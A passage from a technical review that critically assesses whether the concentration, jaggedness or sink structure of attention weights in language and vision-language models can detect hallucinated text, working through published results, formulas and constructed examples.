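Most of the signal came from a minority of attention heads. Using only the 100 heads with the largest coefficients lowered LLaMA-7B's AUROC with Fourier energy from 0.82 to 0.79 on RAGTruth and from 0.76 to 0.72 on HalluRAG. Using only ten heads lowered it to 0.70 and 0.64. The researchers describe 100 heads as recovering over 95% of the AUROC, but this makes the result look better than it is because guessing already gives 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the 100 heads kept about 91% of the advantage over guessing on RAGTruth and 85% on HalluRAG.

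This does not conflict with van Dijk's finding that a probe improved slightly without its 50 most heavily weighted heads. If many heads carry overlapping information, a probe can do well using either a small group of heads or only the remaining ones.

Transfer between tasks was better than for the lookback ratio but far from complete. The table shows token-level AUROCs for LLaMA-7B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fourier energy | Lookback ratio |
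|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Business descriptions | 0.667 | 0.634 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.678 | 0.662 |
| Business descriptions | Questions | 0.828 | 0.784 |
| Business descriptions | Summaries | 0.704 | 0.640 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.823 | 0.774 |
| Summaries | Business descriptions | 0.723 | 0.721 |

Fourier energy did better in all six cases, by 0.035 on average. The comparison omits entropy, so it does not show whether the advantage comes from jaggedness or whether any measure of the shape of attention would transfer just as well.

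Detectors that used only attention to the model's own earlier words did almost as well as those that used only attention to the source, which is the most awkward result for the idea of consistent evidence attribution. On RAGTruth, LLaMA-7B's AUROC was 0.814 with Fourier energy over the source alone and 0.794 with energy over the response alone. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.867 and 0.853. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be how a word fits into the response, or what kind of word it is, rather than how steadily the model attends to evidence.

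### What the energy measures

The energy of a row of weights depends on concentration as well as jaggedness. Parseval's theorem, a standard result about the Fourier transform, states that the sum of the squared values of a signal equals the combined energy of its waves. One of those waves is constant and represents the average weight. If the weights over *n* positions sum to *A*, the constant wave has energy *A*²/*n*. The energy in all the other waves is therefore

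$$E = \sum_j \alpha_j^2 - \frac{A^2}{n} = n \times \text{variance}$$

Like variance, this energy rises with concentration when *n* and *A* are fixed. The filter also determines which waves count toward it. The four-position example below shows the effect, using squared energies.

| Weights | Entropy (nats) | Energy, all frequencies | Energy, highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
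| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows contain the same weights in a different order, so no measure of spread can distinguish them. The high-pass filter can, because only the alternating row of the two has energy at the highest frequency. Fragmentation is therefore a different property from spread, as Qi and colleagues argue. But the first row, with all its attention on one token, has more high-frequency energy than either middle row.

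The same happens in longer texts. An isolated spike has equal energy at every frequency, so a filter that keeps only frequencies from 0.45 to 0.5 keeps about a tenth of its energy. Suppose a head puts all its weight on a 1,000-token source. The filtered energy is about 0.1 if the weight falls on one token, 0.01 if it is divided evenly among ten scattered tokens, and 0.0005 if those ten tokens are adjacent. Moving the weight from adjacent to scattered tokens raises the energy about twentyfold without changing the entropy, and putting it all on one token raises the energy another tenfold.

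Equal contributions at every frequency may also explain why the cut-off mattered so little. If most rows consist of a few isolated spikes, moving the cut-off rescales all the scores by roughly the same factor, so their order barely changes.

Energy also depends on how much attention a head places on the source. If a head doubles all its source weights, taking the extra from elsewhere, the energy score doubles even though the shape of its attention over the source is the same. A high score can therefore mean that a head attends more to the source, that it concentrates on fewer tokens, or that its attention is more fragmented.

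The poor results for variance are surprising, because variance differs from the unfiltered energy only by a factor of *n*, but this difference in scale probably explains them. With 1,000 positions, variance cannot exceed 0.001, whereas the energy score can approach 1. Qi and colleagues used logistic regression with its default penalty on large coefficients, and a classifier needs very large coefficients to use very small inputs. Unless they rescaled the features first, the penalty would have suppressed variance almost entirely. The variance results also appear to contain a copying error, since LLaMA-13B and Mistral-7B have identical question-answering scores to four decimal places. The low scores for variance are therefore poor evidence that spread is uninformative, especially as the entropy probe did well.

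### A proof about mixed topics

Qi and colleagues support their hypothesis with a proof for a simplified attention head. They measure roughness, *R*, as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring weights. They assume that the source mixes *K* topics and that each token's topic is drawn at random.

Two neighbouring tokens then belong to different topics with probability 1 − 1/*K*. The proof assumes that the average scores of any two topics differ by at least Δ, so the average squared difference between neighbouring scores is at least (1 − 1/*K*)Δ². Softmax passes these jumps on to the weights. If two neighbours share a total weight *m* and their scores differ by *d*, their weights differ by

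$$\alpha_{j+1} - \alpha_j = m \tanh(d/2)$$

For example, neighbours that share half the weight and differ by 1 in score differ by 0.23 in weight. A further assumption is that the jumps often occur where the head places substantial weight, because a jump between two neglected positions would hardly change the weights. Adding up the differences gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C\,(t-2)\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\Delta^2$$

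where *t* is the position of the token to be predicted and *C* does not depend on *K*. The lower limit on roughness therefore rises with the number of topics.

The researchers present this as preliminary intuition, and it supports little more than that. Real passages tend to stay on one topic for many tokens. The effect of *K* also levels off quickly, because the factor 1 − 1/*K* is already 0.5 for two topics and cannot exceed 1. *R* cannot exceed 2 at any length, so *C* must shrink as the text grows, and the formula guarantees little for a source of several hundred tokens.

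A more serious problem is that the proof does not link its result to hallucination. The number of topics depends on the source, which is the same for the supported and unsupported words in one response. Any difference between these words would have to come from their queries, which determine Δ, and the proof does not show why an unsupported word should have the larger Δ. Moreover, a head that puts all its weight on one token in the middle of the text has a roughness of exactly 2, the maximum, even though its attention is perfectly focused.

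### Sharper peaks and diffuse attention

The unsupported word "December" has sharper attention peaks, which usually mean more concentrated attention when the number of positions and the total weight are fixed. That would contradict the claim. But attention with many peaks can still be diffuse. In the 1,000-token example, a head that divides its weight among 50 scattered tokens has an entropy of 3.91 nats and a filtered energy of about 0.002, while one that divides its weight among ten adjacent tokens has an entropy of 2.30 nats and a filtered energy of 0.0005. If the unsupported word had the first pattern and the supported word the second, the observation would fit both the claim and the jaggedness hypothesis.

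The published results do not show which pattern is typical. Qi and colleagues report the average size of the classifier's coefficients without their signs, so their charts show which layers mattered (those around layer 14 in LLaMA-7B) but not whether high energy predicted hallucination or supported text. They also show a supported and an unsupported token whose attention over the source had equal entropy in one head but substantially different high-frequency energy. Energy can therefore capture information that entropy does not, but one pair of tokens cannot establish which kind of text generally has higher energy.

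Hallucination may make attention less steady in some heads and steadier in others. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that certain heads attend strongly to the immediately preceding token, and that this attention drops when the model hallucinates. A strong weight on one token is a spike, so hallucination should lower the high-frequency energy over the response in these heads, contrary to the hypothesis. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) tested six attention features in models that describe images and found none whose direction was stable across heads, models, tasks and layers.

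The researchers could run a simple test with the direction fixed by averaging the energy over heads and computing an AUROC with high energy as the sign of hallucination. Dividing the high-frequency energy by the total energy would remove the effect of the total amount. It would also give one isolated spike the same score as ten, so a high ratio could no longer come from concentration on a single token alone.

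### Steadiness across successive tokens

In translation, attention moved less between successive tokens when the model hallucinated. Onyshchuk and colleagues also measured how consistently the decoder returned to the same source position. For each layer, they recorded the position with the largest weight at every step and calculated the entropy of the resulting list. Routing consistency is the negative of this entropy, averaged over layers. It is 0 if the same position always has the largest weight, and −2.30 if the largest weight falls on a different source token for each of ten output tokens.

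Fully detached translations had scores near 0 in every layer. For correct translations, the score fell to −1.77 in the third layer, or about six positions. Treating high consistency as the sign of hallucination gave an AUROC of 0.957 for fully detached translations, slightly above the 0.937 for concentration, but only 0.672 for strongly detached translations and 0.508 for repetitions.

In correct translations, attention moved quickly between source positions for roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled. In hallucinated translations, it was concentrated and nearly static from the first step. This makes sense because a translator has to work through the whole source sentence. For this task, supported text does not go with consistent attention if "consistent" means staying in one place.

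Speech recognition has a similar requirement, since the words should follow the order of the recording. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) measures the correlation between a model's attention to the audio at consecutive steps. It reports that a hallucinating model often returns to the beginning of the audio, which makes successive patterns more alike. *NPUsper* (2026), which adapts OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper for phones, looks for backward jumps instead, because Whisper's attention tends to move forward through the audio for valid words and jump backwards for hallucinated ones. In both cases attention fails to progress through the audio as expected, so a useful measure of steadiness would compare attention with the path the task requires.

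The evidence that steady attention marks supported text comes from descriptions of images, where neighbouring words often refer to the same object. *SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's attention for each word with its attention for the word before. In a single example, attention shifted little at "bus", which was in the picture, and much more at "people", which was not. The paper also introduces a decoding method that favours layers with steady attention. Across four models, removing the comparison between successive tokens from this method raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 35.7% to 38.6%. This is indirect evidence, because the method uses steadiness to choose between layers and does not test whether attention is less steady for hallucinated words.

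### Agreement between heads

*AggTruth* tested agreement between heads on text with a supplied passage. Contrary to the usual intuition, its hypothesis is that all the heads become similar when a model produces unreliable content, because the model lacks a clear focal point. One of its features is the cosine similarity between a head's weights on the passage and those of the layer's other heads. Another is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far a head's weights are from the layer's average.

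In most of the models and datasets the study tested, a majority of heads had a significantly larger average distance for sound text than for hallucinated text, so the heads disagreed more when the passage supported the output. Part of this difference could reflect the amount of attention, since heads also tended to give the passage more attention when the text was sound. The published formula adds up terms for the passage tokens only, so multiplying every weight on the passage by *c* multiplies the distance by √*c*. Raising the total attention on the passage from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore increase the distance by about 15% without any change in how the heads disagree.

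Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores the total weight, but it was the weakest of the study's four features. *AggTruth* reports how far each feature's AUROC fell short of the best method's on each test set. Averaged over four models and both directions of transfer between questions and summaries, the shortfall was 6.3% for cosine similarity, 4.8% for entropy, 4.2% for the plain amount of attention on the passage and 4.1% for the distance. Agreement between heads therefore carries some information about support, but cosine similarity, which isolates that agreement, did worse than adding up the attention on the passage.

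In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite for image descriptions, that heads disagree more on hallucinated objects. But in their main statistical comparison, they average the attention weights over heads before taking the entropy, so the higher entropy they found for hallucinated words could also come from more spread within each head.

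They also measured how far each head diverges from the average, but related this to the model's uncertainty about the next word. Higher divergence went with higher uncertainty for both real and hallucinated objects. Heads may therefore diverge when a word is hard to predict, whether or not the image supports it. Comparing real and hallucinated words at the same level of uncertainty would show whether divergence helps distinguish them.

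## Unsupported text with concentrated attention

Attention can be concentrated while the source fails to support the text, because concentration does not depend on which tokens receive the weight.

### Four constructed cases

Suppose a model summarises a 100-token passage about a brewery. According to the passage, the brewery opened in 1923 and moved to Leeds in 1951. One attention head puts all its weight on the passage. The table gives the head's attention and its entropy in nats for four pieces of output.

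| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Focused** | "Founded in 1923", with 0.95 of the weight on "1923" (entropy 0.43) | "Founded in 1951", with 0.95 of the weight on "1951" (entropy 0.43) |
| **Diffuse** | A sentence that sums up five ten-token sentences, with even weight on those 50 tokens (entropy 3.91) | An invented detail about the founder's family, with even weight on all 100 tokens (entropy 4.61) |

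In the two focused cases, the other 0.05 of the attention weight is spread evenly over the rest of the passage. The claim fits the copied date and the invented detail, but it fails for the wrong year. The weights for the wrong year and the right year differ only in where the peak falls, so no measure of spread can distinguish them. The claim also does badly on the summary sentence, whose entropy is much closer to the invented detail's than to the copied date's.

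How much this matters depends on how common each case is. Let *p* be the share of unsupported tokens that have focused attention, and *q* the share of supported tokens that have diffuse attention. If high entropy counts as a sign of hallucination and ties count as half, then with the entropies above

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{p\,(1+q)}{2}$$

With *p* and *q* both at 0.1, the AUROC is 0.945. With both at 0.5, it is 0.625. If 90% of the unsupported tokens are focused and 20% of the supported ones are diffuse, it falls to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The same measure could therefore work very well on one dataset and be useless on another because the model makes different kinds of mistakes.

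### Concentration on an attention sink

Hallucinated translations often put most of their attention on punctuation or the end-of-sentence marker. Bazarova and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models that answer from a passage. In the heads that best separated hallucinated from grounded responses, the hallucinated responses often attended strongly to the first token, more than the grounded ones did.

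Bazarova and colleagues connect this with copying heads, also called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. When there is none, the head attends to the first token by default. They ranked the heads of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by how strongly they copy. The heads their detector selected most often were frequently among the top 25 of 1,024.

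They could therefore choose heads without hallucination labels. Their score is the length of the links that join the response to the prompt. They averaged it over the top four copying heads and treated longer links as the sign of hallucination, which is close to a test with the direction fixed in advance. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those for heads chosen using labelled examples. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, and MS MARCO is the source of RAGTruth's question-answering task.

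| Model and dataset | Heads chosen with labels | Top four copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Hallucinated text can have both longer links and strong attention to the first token if grounded text has even stronger links to the prompt. The first token belongs to the prompt, so a hallucinated word that gives it a weight of 0.7 can join the prompt through a link of 0.3. A copied word with a weight of 0.95 on its match needs a link of only 0.05. The grounded word's attention would then be more concentrated, as the claim predicts, but the hallucinated word's attention would hardly be diffuse, with 0.7 of it on one token. The main difference would be that the hallucinated word attends to a default position instead of a matching word.

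Binkowski and colleagues make a broader argument that seems to reverse the claim. They describe hallucination as a transition from "distributed, input-grounded attention" to "compressed, prior-dominated computation". Their measure is the sink score, the average weight that a token receives from itself and all later tokens:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} \alpha_{ui}$$

Here α*ᵤᵢ* is the weight that token *u* gives to token *i*, and *T* is the number of tokens. (The published formula divides by *T* − *i*, which fits positions numbered from zero.)

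Attention can be "distributed" in this sense over the text as a whole and still be "focused" in the claim's sense for each token. Suppose each token in a 200-token text puts all its weight on the token just before it. The entropy is zero at every step, so attention is perfectly focused. But the tenth token receives attention from only one of the 191 tokens that could attend to it, so its sink score is about 0.005. Attention would also be both focused and distributed in a head that copies a long quotation.

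A high sink score for the first token does imply concentration. If the first token has a score of *s*, the average entropy of the head is at most

$$h(s) + (1-s)\log(T-1)$$

where *h*(*s*) is the entropy of the two-way split between the first token and everything else. For a score of 0.8 in a 200-token text, this limit is 1.56 nats, compared with 5.30 for perfectly even attention over 200 tokens. So if hallucination raises the first token's score this far, hallucinated text must have fairly concentrated attention in that head. A low score has no such implication, because the attention may be either diffuse or sharp and moving.

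Binkowski and colleagues' detector, SinkProbe, feeds the highest sink scores from each head to logistic regression. They tested it on seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 dataset-model combinations, ahead of Lookback Lens, Bazarova and colleagues' link lengths and several other attention features.

Its lead was small, with an AUROC at most 2.2% higher than the runner-up's in relative terms in 22 of its 23 wins. The reported figures also use the best of nine settings for the number of scores per head, while Lookback Lens and the link lengths have no such setting. Even so, the results show that a few extreme values from each head contain about as much information as more elaborate features.

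The labels record whether an answer agreed with a reference, so this tests correctness. Some of the datasets come with passages, but the prompts may not have included them. The models answered 76% to 82% of the SQuADv2 questions wrongly, which is a very high error rate for a model that can see the passage. If the passages were missing, we can learn little from these results about text written from a source.

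Sinks usually add little to a head's output because their value vectors are small, but Binkowski and colleagues report that SinkProbe relied more on sinks with large value vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe tended to rely most on middle layers where the size of the attention output differed most between hallucinated and sound answers, though there were exceptions. There may therefore be two kinds of concentration that attention weights alone cannot distinguish: a copying head may be idle because it has nothing to copy, or a head may repeatedly add a large vector from one token.

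The researchers also argue that earlier detectors depended on sinks without their designers realising it. The relation is exact for one of them, a detector based on the eigenvalues of the attention graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how tokens are connected. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the eigenvalues are just the diagonal entries, and each equals a sink score minus self-attention:

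$$\lambda_i = s_i - \alpha_{ii}$$

The other relations are looser. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that sink scores and the lookback ratio are connected only indirectly, through the requirement that a head's weights sum to 1, and have no algebraic link.

Sink scores also mix self-attention with attention from later tokens, and self-attention counts for more near the end of a text. The last token receives attention only from itself, so its sink score is its self-attention, and the scores of the tokens just before it average only a few weights. In a model whose self-attention rises during hallucination, as it does in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, some late tokens could look like sinks even though no later token attends to them much. This may be one reason the lower-ranked sinks in Binkowski and colleagues' data were often in the answer instead of the prompt.

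Like other trained probes, SinkProbe does not establish the direction of the effect. A version trained to keep only the most useful features retained 1% to 4% of all features, and their coefficients could be positive or negative. The published charts add up the coefficients' absolute values, so they do not show which sign was more common. Binkowski and colleagues call the signal correlational and suggest testing whether changing how sinks form would reduce hallucination.

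### Concentration on misleading text

A model can also focus its attention on irrelevant material in a passage. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured this in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant but superficially related information added. The model put far more attention on the added tokens when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

This experiment has an advantage over measuring entropy because the distracting material was known in advance. But it measured how much attention went to the distractors, not how widely attention was spread. It also compared different problems, and a confusing problem might both draw attention to the distractor and cause errors for some other reason. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would rule out that explanation. The paper also notes that a model may attend to a distractor to identify and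 dismiss it.

Other studies show that misleading text does harm but give less detail about attention. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), irrelevant passages affected answer quality even when the prompt also contained a relevant document. *When RAG Hurts* (2026) reports that retrieved text drew attention away from an accompanying image and its relevant regions.

The best causal evidence concerns conflicts between sources. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) studied models that receive an image and a text with a false premise about an object in it. The experiment worked as follows:

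1. The model processes a conflicting input. The researchers compare how likely it finds the object implied by the false text and the object actually shown.
2. They replace the output of one attention head with that head's output from a clean run.
3. They measure how far the preference for the false object changes.

Some heads pushed the model towards the false answer and others pushed against it, so individual heads can help cause an unsupported answer when the prompt contains misleading text. But the intervention replaces everything a head contributes, so it does not show whether the harmful heads had focused attention.

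Real errors often resemble the brewery's wrong founding year. In a RAGTruth example quoted in *LettuceDetect* (2025), a model wrote "highest 75%" where the source had "lowest 75% or highest 25%". Both parts of the wrong phrase occur in the source, so a head could attend sharply to each. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a source in which an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The model changed this to "100 passengers and 5 crew".

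RAGTruth's annotators had missed the second error. The same paper relabelled the dataset and added 3,540 hallucinated spans, 900 of which were numerical or logical inconsistencies. Missed errors could bias tests of the claim. If a model attends sharply to the wrong number and the error is unlabelled, the case counts for the claim when it should count against it.

### Attention that settles early on a wrong answer

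Attention may also concentrate because the model has committed to a mistake. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) describes this in diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked response and fill it in over several steps. Every token can attend to tokens on both sides, so an early guess anywhere in the response can influence the rest.

In one case, the question was who managed Sheffield Wednesday when the football club won the League Cup in 1991. The correct answer is Ron Atkinson. By step 9, the model had produced the surname "Kendall", which belongs to another well-known manager, Howard Kendall. The answer was "David Kendall" by step 13 and ended as "Brian Kendall" at step 15. According to Hemmat and colleagues, attention was diffuse at first, then concentrated on "Kendall", and finally reinforced the model's earlier guess. In the other case, the question was whether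 two dog breeds, the Kanni and the Bloodhound, came from the same continent. The model answered "yes" at the first step and never changed its answer, although the Kanni comes from India and the Bloodhound from Europe. The researchers describe the attention here as rigid from an early stage.

If these descriptions are right, focused attention accompanied a wrong answer in both cases, and in the first case attention became more focused as the error became more specific. But the researchers don't give attention values for either case. A stable answer would probably produce stable attention whether it was right or wrong, so the dog-breed example needs a comparison with a correct answer that also stayed the same from the first step.

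The measurements in the same paper are less direct. Hemmat and colleagues tested on trivia questions whether the share of attention going to the prompt is larger for factual tokens than for hallucinated ones. The AUROC was 0.52 on Natural Questions, which is about chance, and 0.42 on TriviaQA, where the share tended to be slightly larger for hallucinated tokens. This is unsurprising because the model answers these questions from memory.

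Their trained detector, which combines attention with the model's hidden states over several steps, did much better, at 0.87 and 0.85. To show that the attention links matter, the researchers removed them all, and scores on a related test of whole responses fell to between 0.40 and 0.49. However, by the published formulas, a token's hidden state enters the detector only through messages sent along those links. Without them, the detector receives almost no information of any kind, so the drop does not show how much the attention pattern itself contributes.

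### Contradictions and additions

The constructed cases suggest that the concentration of attention should depend on the type of error. A contradiction changes a statement in the source, so there is a closely related passage to attend to, whereas an addition may have no counterpart in the source.

Yamada and Arase's *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) found a large difference of this kind using similarity instead of attention. They masked each word of a response and used a small language model to find the source token that best matched the gap. They treated a weak best match as a sign of hallucination. On RAGTruth's question-answering and summary tasks, the method found 76% of the hallucinated text in obvious additions and 83% in subtle ones, but only 16% in obvious contradictions and 18% in subtle ones.

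One source reported that a pharmacists' association opposed laws that would require or prohibit taking part in lethal injections. The response falsely described the association as urging laws against taking part. The method accepted "urged" because its match to the source scored 0.787, above the cut-off of 0.68. A correct paraphrase, "found" for "located", scored lower, at 0.723.

Similarity in a separate model does not establish that attention is sharper for contradictions than for additions, though this is reasonable to expect because attention heads also work by matching. Ogasa and Arase's attention-based detector gave mixed results. In news summaries, it found 47% of the tokens in obvious additions but only 16% of those in obvious contradictions, much as in question answering. In business descriptions, it found a larger share of the contradictions than of the additions. The fine-tuned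 Llama-3-8B also found 44% of the contradictions there, far more than in question answering. Contradictions of structured business data may therefore be a different kind of error that is easier to recognise.

The mix of errors also varies by task. The table uses Ogasa and Arase's token counts for the RAGTruth test set. The last column gives the earlier formula's result under the extreme assumption that all contradictions and supported tokens have focused attention and all additions have diffuse attention.

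| Task | Hallucinated tokens | Share that are contradictions | Hypothetical AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 6,263 | 8% | 0.96 |
| News summaries | 3,485 | 35% | 0.82 |
| Business descriptions | 7,334 | 49% | 0.75 |

Under this assumption, entropy would work very well for question answering even though it could not detect any contradictions. A good overall result on such a dataset would therefore not show that the claim holds for both types of error. RAGTruth labels the type of each hallucinated span, so researchers could compute separate AUROCs for contradictions and additions.

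The performance of other kinds of detector also depends on the type of error. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) compared SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model's repeated answers agree, with a method that combines several sources of evidence. On obvious contradictions, both had AUROCs of about 0.73. On invented content, the combined method's AUROC was 0.105 higher, and 0.18 higher when the invention was subtle, because the model tended to invent the same detail each time. A difference in detection between contradictions and invented content is therefore not by itself evidence about attention.

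Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, also divide errors into two types, but define them differently. Their intrinsic hallucinations contradict or add to the supplied context, while their extrinsic hallucinations come from gaps in the model's knowledge. They conclude that detectors based on attention to the input work best for intrinsic hallucinations, and that checking whether repeated answers agree in meaning works best for extrinsic ones.

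The first conclusion looks like support for the idea that sound text attends to its source. The details make this doubtful. Their method gives each new token a confidence *cₜ*, which combines its probability *pₜ* with the confidence of the previous token:

$$c_t = a\,p_t + (1-a)\,w_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here *a* is a constant between 0 and 1, and *wₜ* is an attention value. In one version, *wₜ* is the average weight per input token, and in another it is the average weight per earlier token of any kind. Because a head's weights sum to 1, the second average depends almost entirely on the number of earlier tokens. With 500 earlier tokens, it cannot exceed 0.002, however the head distributes its attention.

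Yet the two versions had the same AUROC, 0.722, for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about passages that contradict themselves. Hajji and colleagues attribute the similarity to how small the attention values are. But if *wₜ* is close to zero, the second term of the formula is too, and attention hardly affects the score. Perplexity, which uses the same token probabilities, had an AUROC of only 0.504, so something else must explain the improvement.

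The method could partly be separating short answers from long ones. Its score is the average of −log *cₜ*. If the first token's confidence is simply its probability, every later token adds an extra −log *a* to the total. With *a* at 0.2, this raises the average by nothing for a one-token answer and by 1.45 for a ten-token answer. Replacing *wₜ* with zero would show whether attention contributes anything.

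### Focus on relevant evidence

A defender of the claim can object that it links supported text to attention focused on relevant evidence. Qi and colleagues' version refers to focused evidence attribution, and "1951", the year of the move, is not evidence for the year of the founding. On this reading, sharp attention to a sink, a distractor or a wrong date would not be a counterexample.

This reply works for all four brewery cases. For the correct year, the head puts 0.95 of its weight on the relevant evidence, compared with about 0.0005 for the wrong year. For the summary, it puts 1.00 on the five supporting sentences. For the invented detail, the weight on supporting evidence is zero because no such evidence exists. These weights separate supported from unsupported text perfectly, whereas entropy has an AUROC of 0.625 if the four cases are equally common.

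But the measure that works here is the amount of attention on relevant tokens, not its spread. The summary sentence passes the test although its attention is divided among 50 tokens. The test also requires identifying the relevant tokens, which attention entropy cannot do. People can mark the evidence in advance, as crowd workers did for HotpotQA, but a detector in use has no such markings. A second model could find the evidence automatically, but a model that can work out that "1923" answers the question and "1951" does not could check the answer directly, without attention weights.

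Relevance also has to be defined independently of the output. If "relevant" means "supports what the model wrote", an unsupported statement has no relevant evidence by definition, so no example could disprove the claim. Defining it as "needed to answer the question" allows counterexamples, because a model may attend to the right evidence and still misstate it. The source sentence about the 100 people is relevant by this standard, and a model could attend to it closely while writing "100 passengers".

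## Tests on models that describe images

Images allow a clearer test than text because an object in a picture has a visible location. A vision-language model divides the picture into a grid of patches, turns each patch into a token, and processes these tokens along with the text. When the model writes "dog", researchers can lay its attention weights over the picture and see whether they fall on a dog. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that most of these studies used, divides each picture into 576 patches in a 24 by 24 grid.

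Object hallucination means naming an object that does not appear in the picture. The picture is the source, so the mention of that object is unsupported. The usual measure is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a model's description with the objects people have labelled in the picture. It gives the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object, and the share of all named objects that are hallucinated. Another benchmark, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Most of the photographs come from COCO, a large collection with object labels and human captions.

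A hallucinated object has no correct location in the image, so attention for it can never fall in the right place, as it can for a real object. Researchers can only examine how widely that attention spreads and what it falls on.

### Compact attention for real objects

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, report that attention was focused for objects in the picture and diffuse for hallucinated ones, as the claim predicts. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B describe 4,000 COCO photographs. In one example, attention for "camera" clustered tightly on the camera, while attention for "wristwatch", which was not in the picture, scattered across the image.

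They measured this with a dispersion score, computed for each layer as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads.
2. Keep the tenth of the patches with the most attention.
3. Join neighbouring patches into regions, and discard very small regions as probable attention sinks.
4. Add up the attention on the remaining regions, which gives *m*.
5. Compute the entropy of the attention outside the top tenth, and divide it by the logarithm of the number of patches.

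The score is (1 − *m*) multiplied by the entropy from the last step. In all three models, it was lower for real objects than for hallucinated ones in the early and middle layers. Classifiers trained on the scores from every layer had AUROCs of 0.86 for LLaVA, 0.93 for Qwen and 0.90 for InternVL. For LLaVA, no single block of layers gave an AUROC above 0.72, so much of the performance came from combining layers. The classifiers could also have learned to treat a higher score in some layers as a sign of a real object.

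The dispersion score and attention entropy can rank two attention patterns in opposite orders. In the constructed example below, 0.8 of the attention falls on the place named, and the rest spreads evenly over the other patches.

| Where 0.8 of the attention falls | Normalised entropy | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated patch | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| A block of 6 by 6 patches | 0.73 | 0.20 |

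Attention on the isolated patch is the more focused case when measured by entropy. The dispersion score instead discards that patch as a sink and treats the attention as almost completely diffuse. This is sensible for a detector, but it means the finding links real objects to attention on sizeable connected regions, which is not the same as low entropy.

The total amount of attention on the image may also contribute to the difference in dispersion. The published formula does not rescale the weights to sum to 1 over the image, so *m* falls whenever the model attends less to the image overall. In their study of attention distraction, Li and colleagues found that attention to the image fades as a description gets longer, and that hallucinated objects cluster towards the end. Some of the difference could therefore come from a word's position in the description. Comparing real and hallucinated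 objects at similar positions would remove this effect.

The higher attention entropy that Li and colleagues found for hallucinated words, mainly in LLaVA-1.5-7B and with a *p*-value below 0.01, also comes from weights that they did not rescale. If *A* is the amount of attention on the image and *H* is the entropy after rescaling, their measure equals

$$A H - A \log A$$

With *H* at 5 nats, the measure falls from 1.32 to 0.73 as *A* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Fading attention to the image therefore cannot explain why the measure was higher for hallucinated words. This makes the result better evidence of real spread than it first appears, unless hallucinated words received more image attention in the layers measured.

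In their results, the distribution of entropy had a single peak for real words but two peaks and a long tail for hallucinated ones. That would be expected if there is more than one kind of hallucination.

### Spread over patches and spread over objects

Patch entropy rises with an object's size as well as with the model's uncertainty. If a model attends evenly to all 200 patches of a sofa, the entropy is 5.30 nats. For a fork that covers four patches, it is 1.39. If the model hallucinates an object while attending evenly to 100 scattered patches, the entropy is 4.61, so its attention appears more focused than it did for the sofa.

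Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, avoid this by measuring spread over kinds of object. A separate segmentation model labels each patch with a class, such as "sofa" or "dog". The researchers rescale the attention over the image, add it up for each class, and compute

$$\text{SAE} = -\frac{1}{\log |C|} \sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of image attention on class *c*, and |*C*| is the number of classes. Attention spread evenly over the whole sofa now scores 0. The method then multiplies (1 − SAE) by the amount of attention on the image and averages the result over all heads in the middle layers. It treats a low result as a sign of hallucination, so this is a direction-fixed test.

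On descriptions of 1,000 COCO photographs, the AUROC was 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 for the 13B version. The best competing score, VAR, uses the amount of attention on the image and reached 0.749 and 0.747. Measuring spread as well as amount therefore seems to add only 0.01 to 0.02. A test of (1 − SAE) alone would show how well spread detects hallucination.

Grouping patches by class creates a new problem, because SAE then depends on how much of the picture each class covers. Suppose grass covers 90% of a picture and three other classes share the rest equally. Attention spread evenly over the whole picture then gives an SAE of 0.31. A model gets the same score if it puts 0.9 of its attention on a sofa that covers a quarter of the picture and divides the rest equally among three other classes. Comparing each class's share of attention with its share of the picture would distinguish the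 two cases.

Like other measures of spread, SAE does not depend on what the model attends to, so it is 0 if a model writes "cat" while attending only to a dog.

### No difference in a diffusion model

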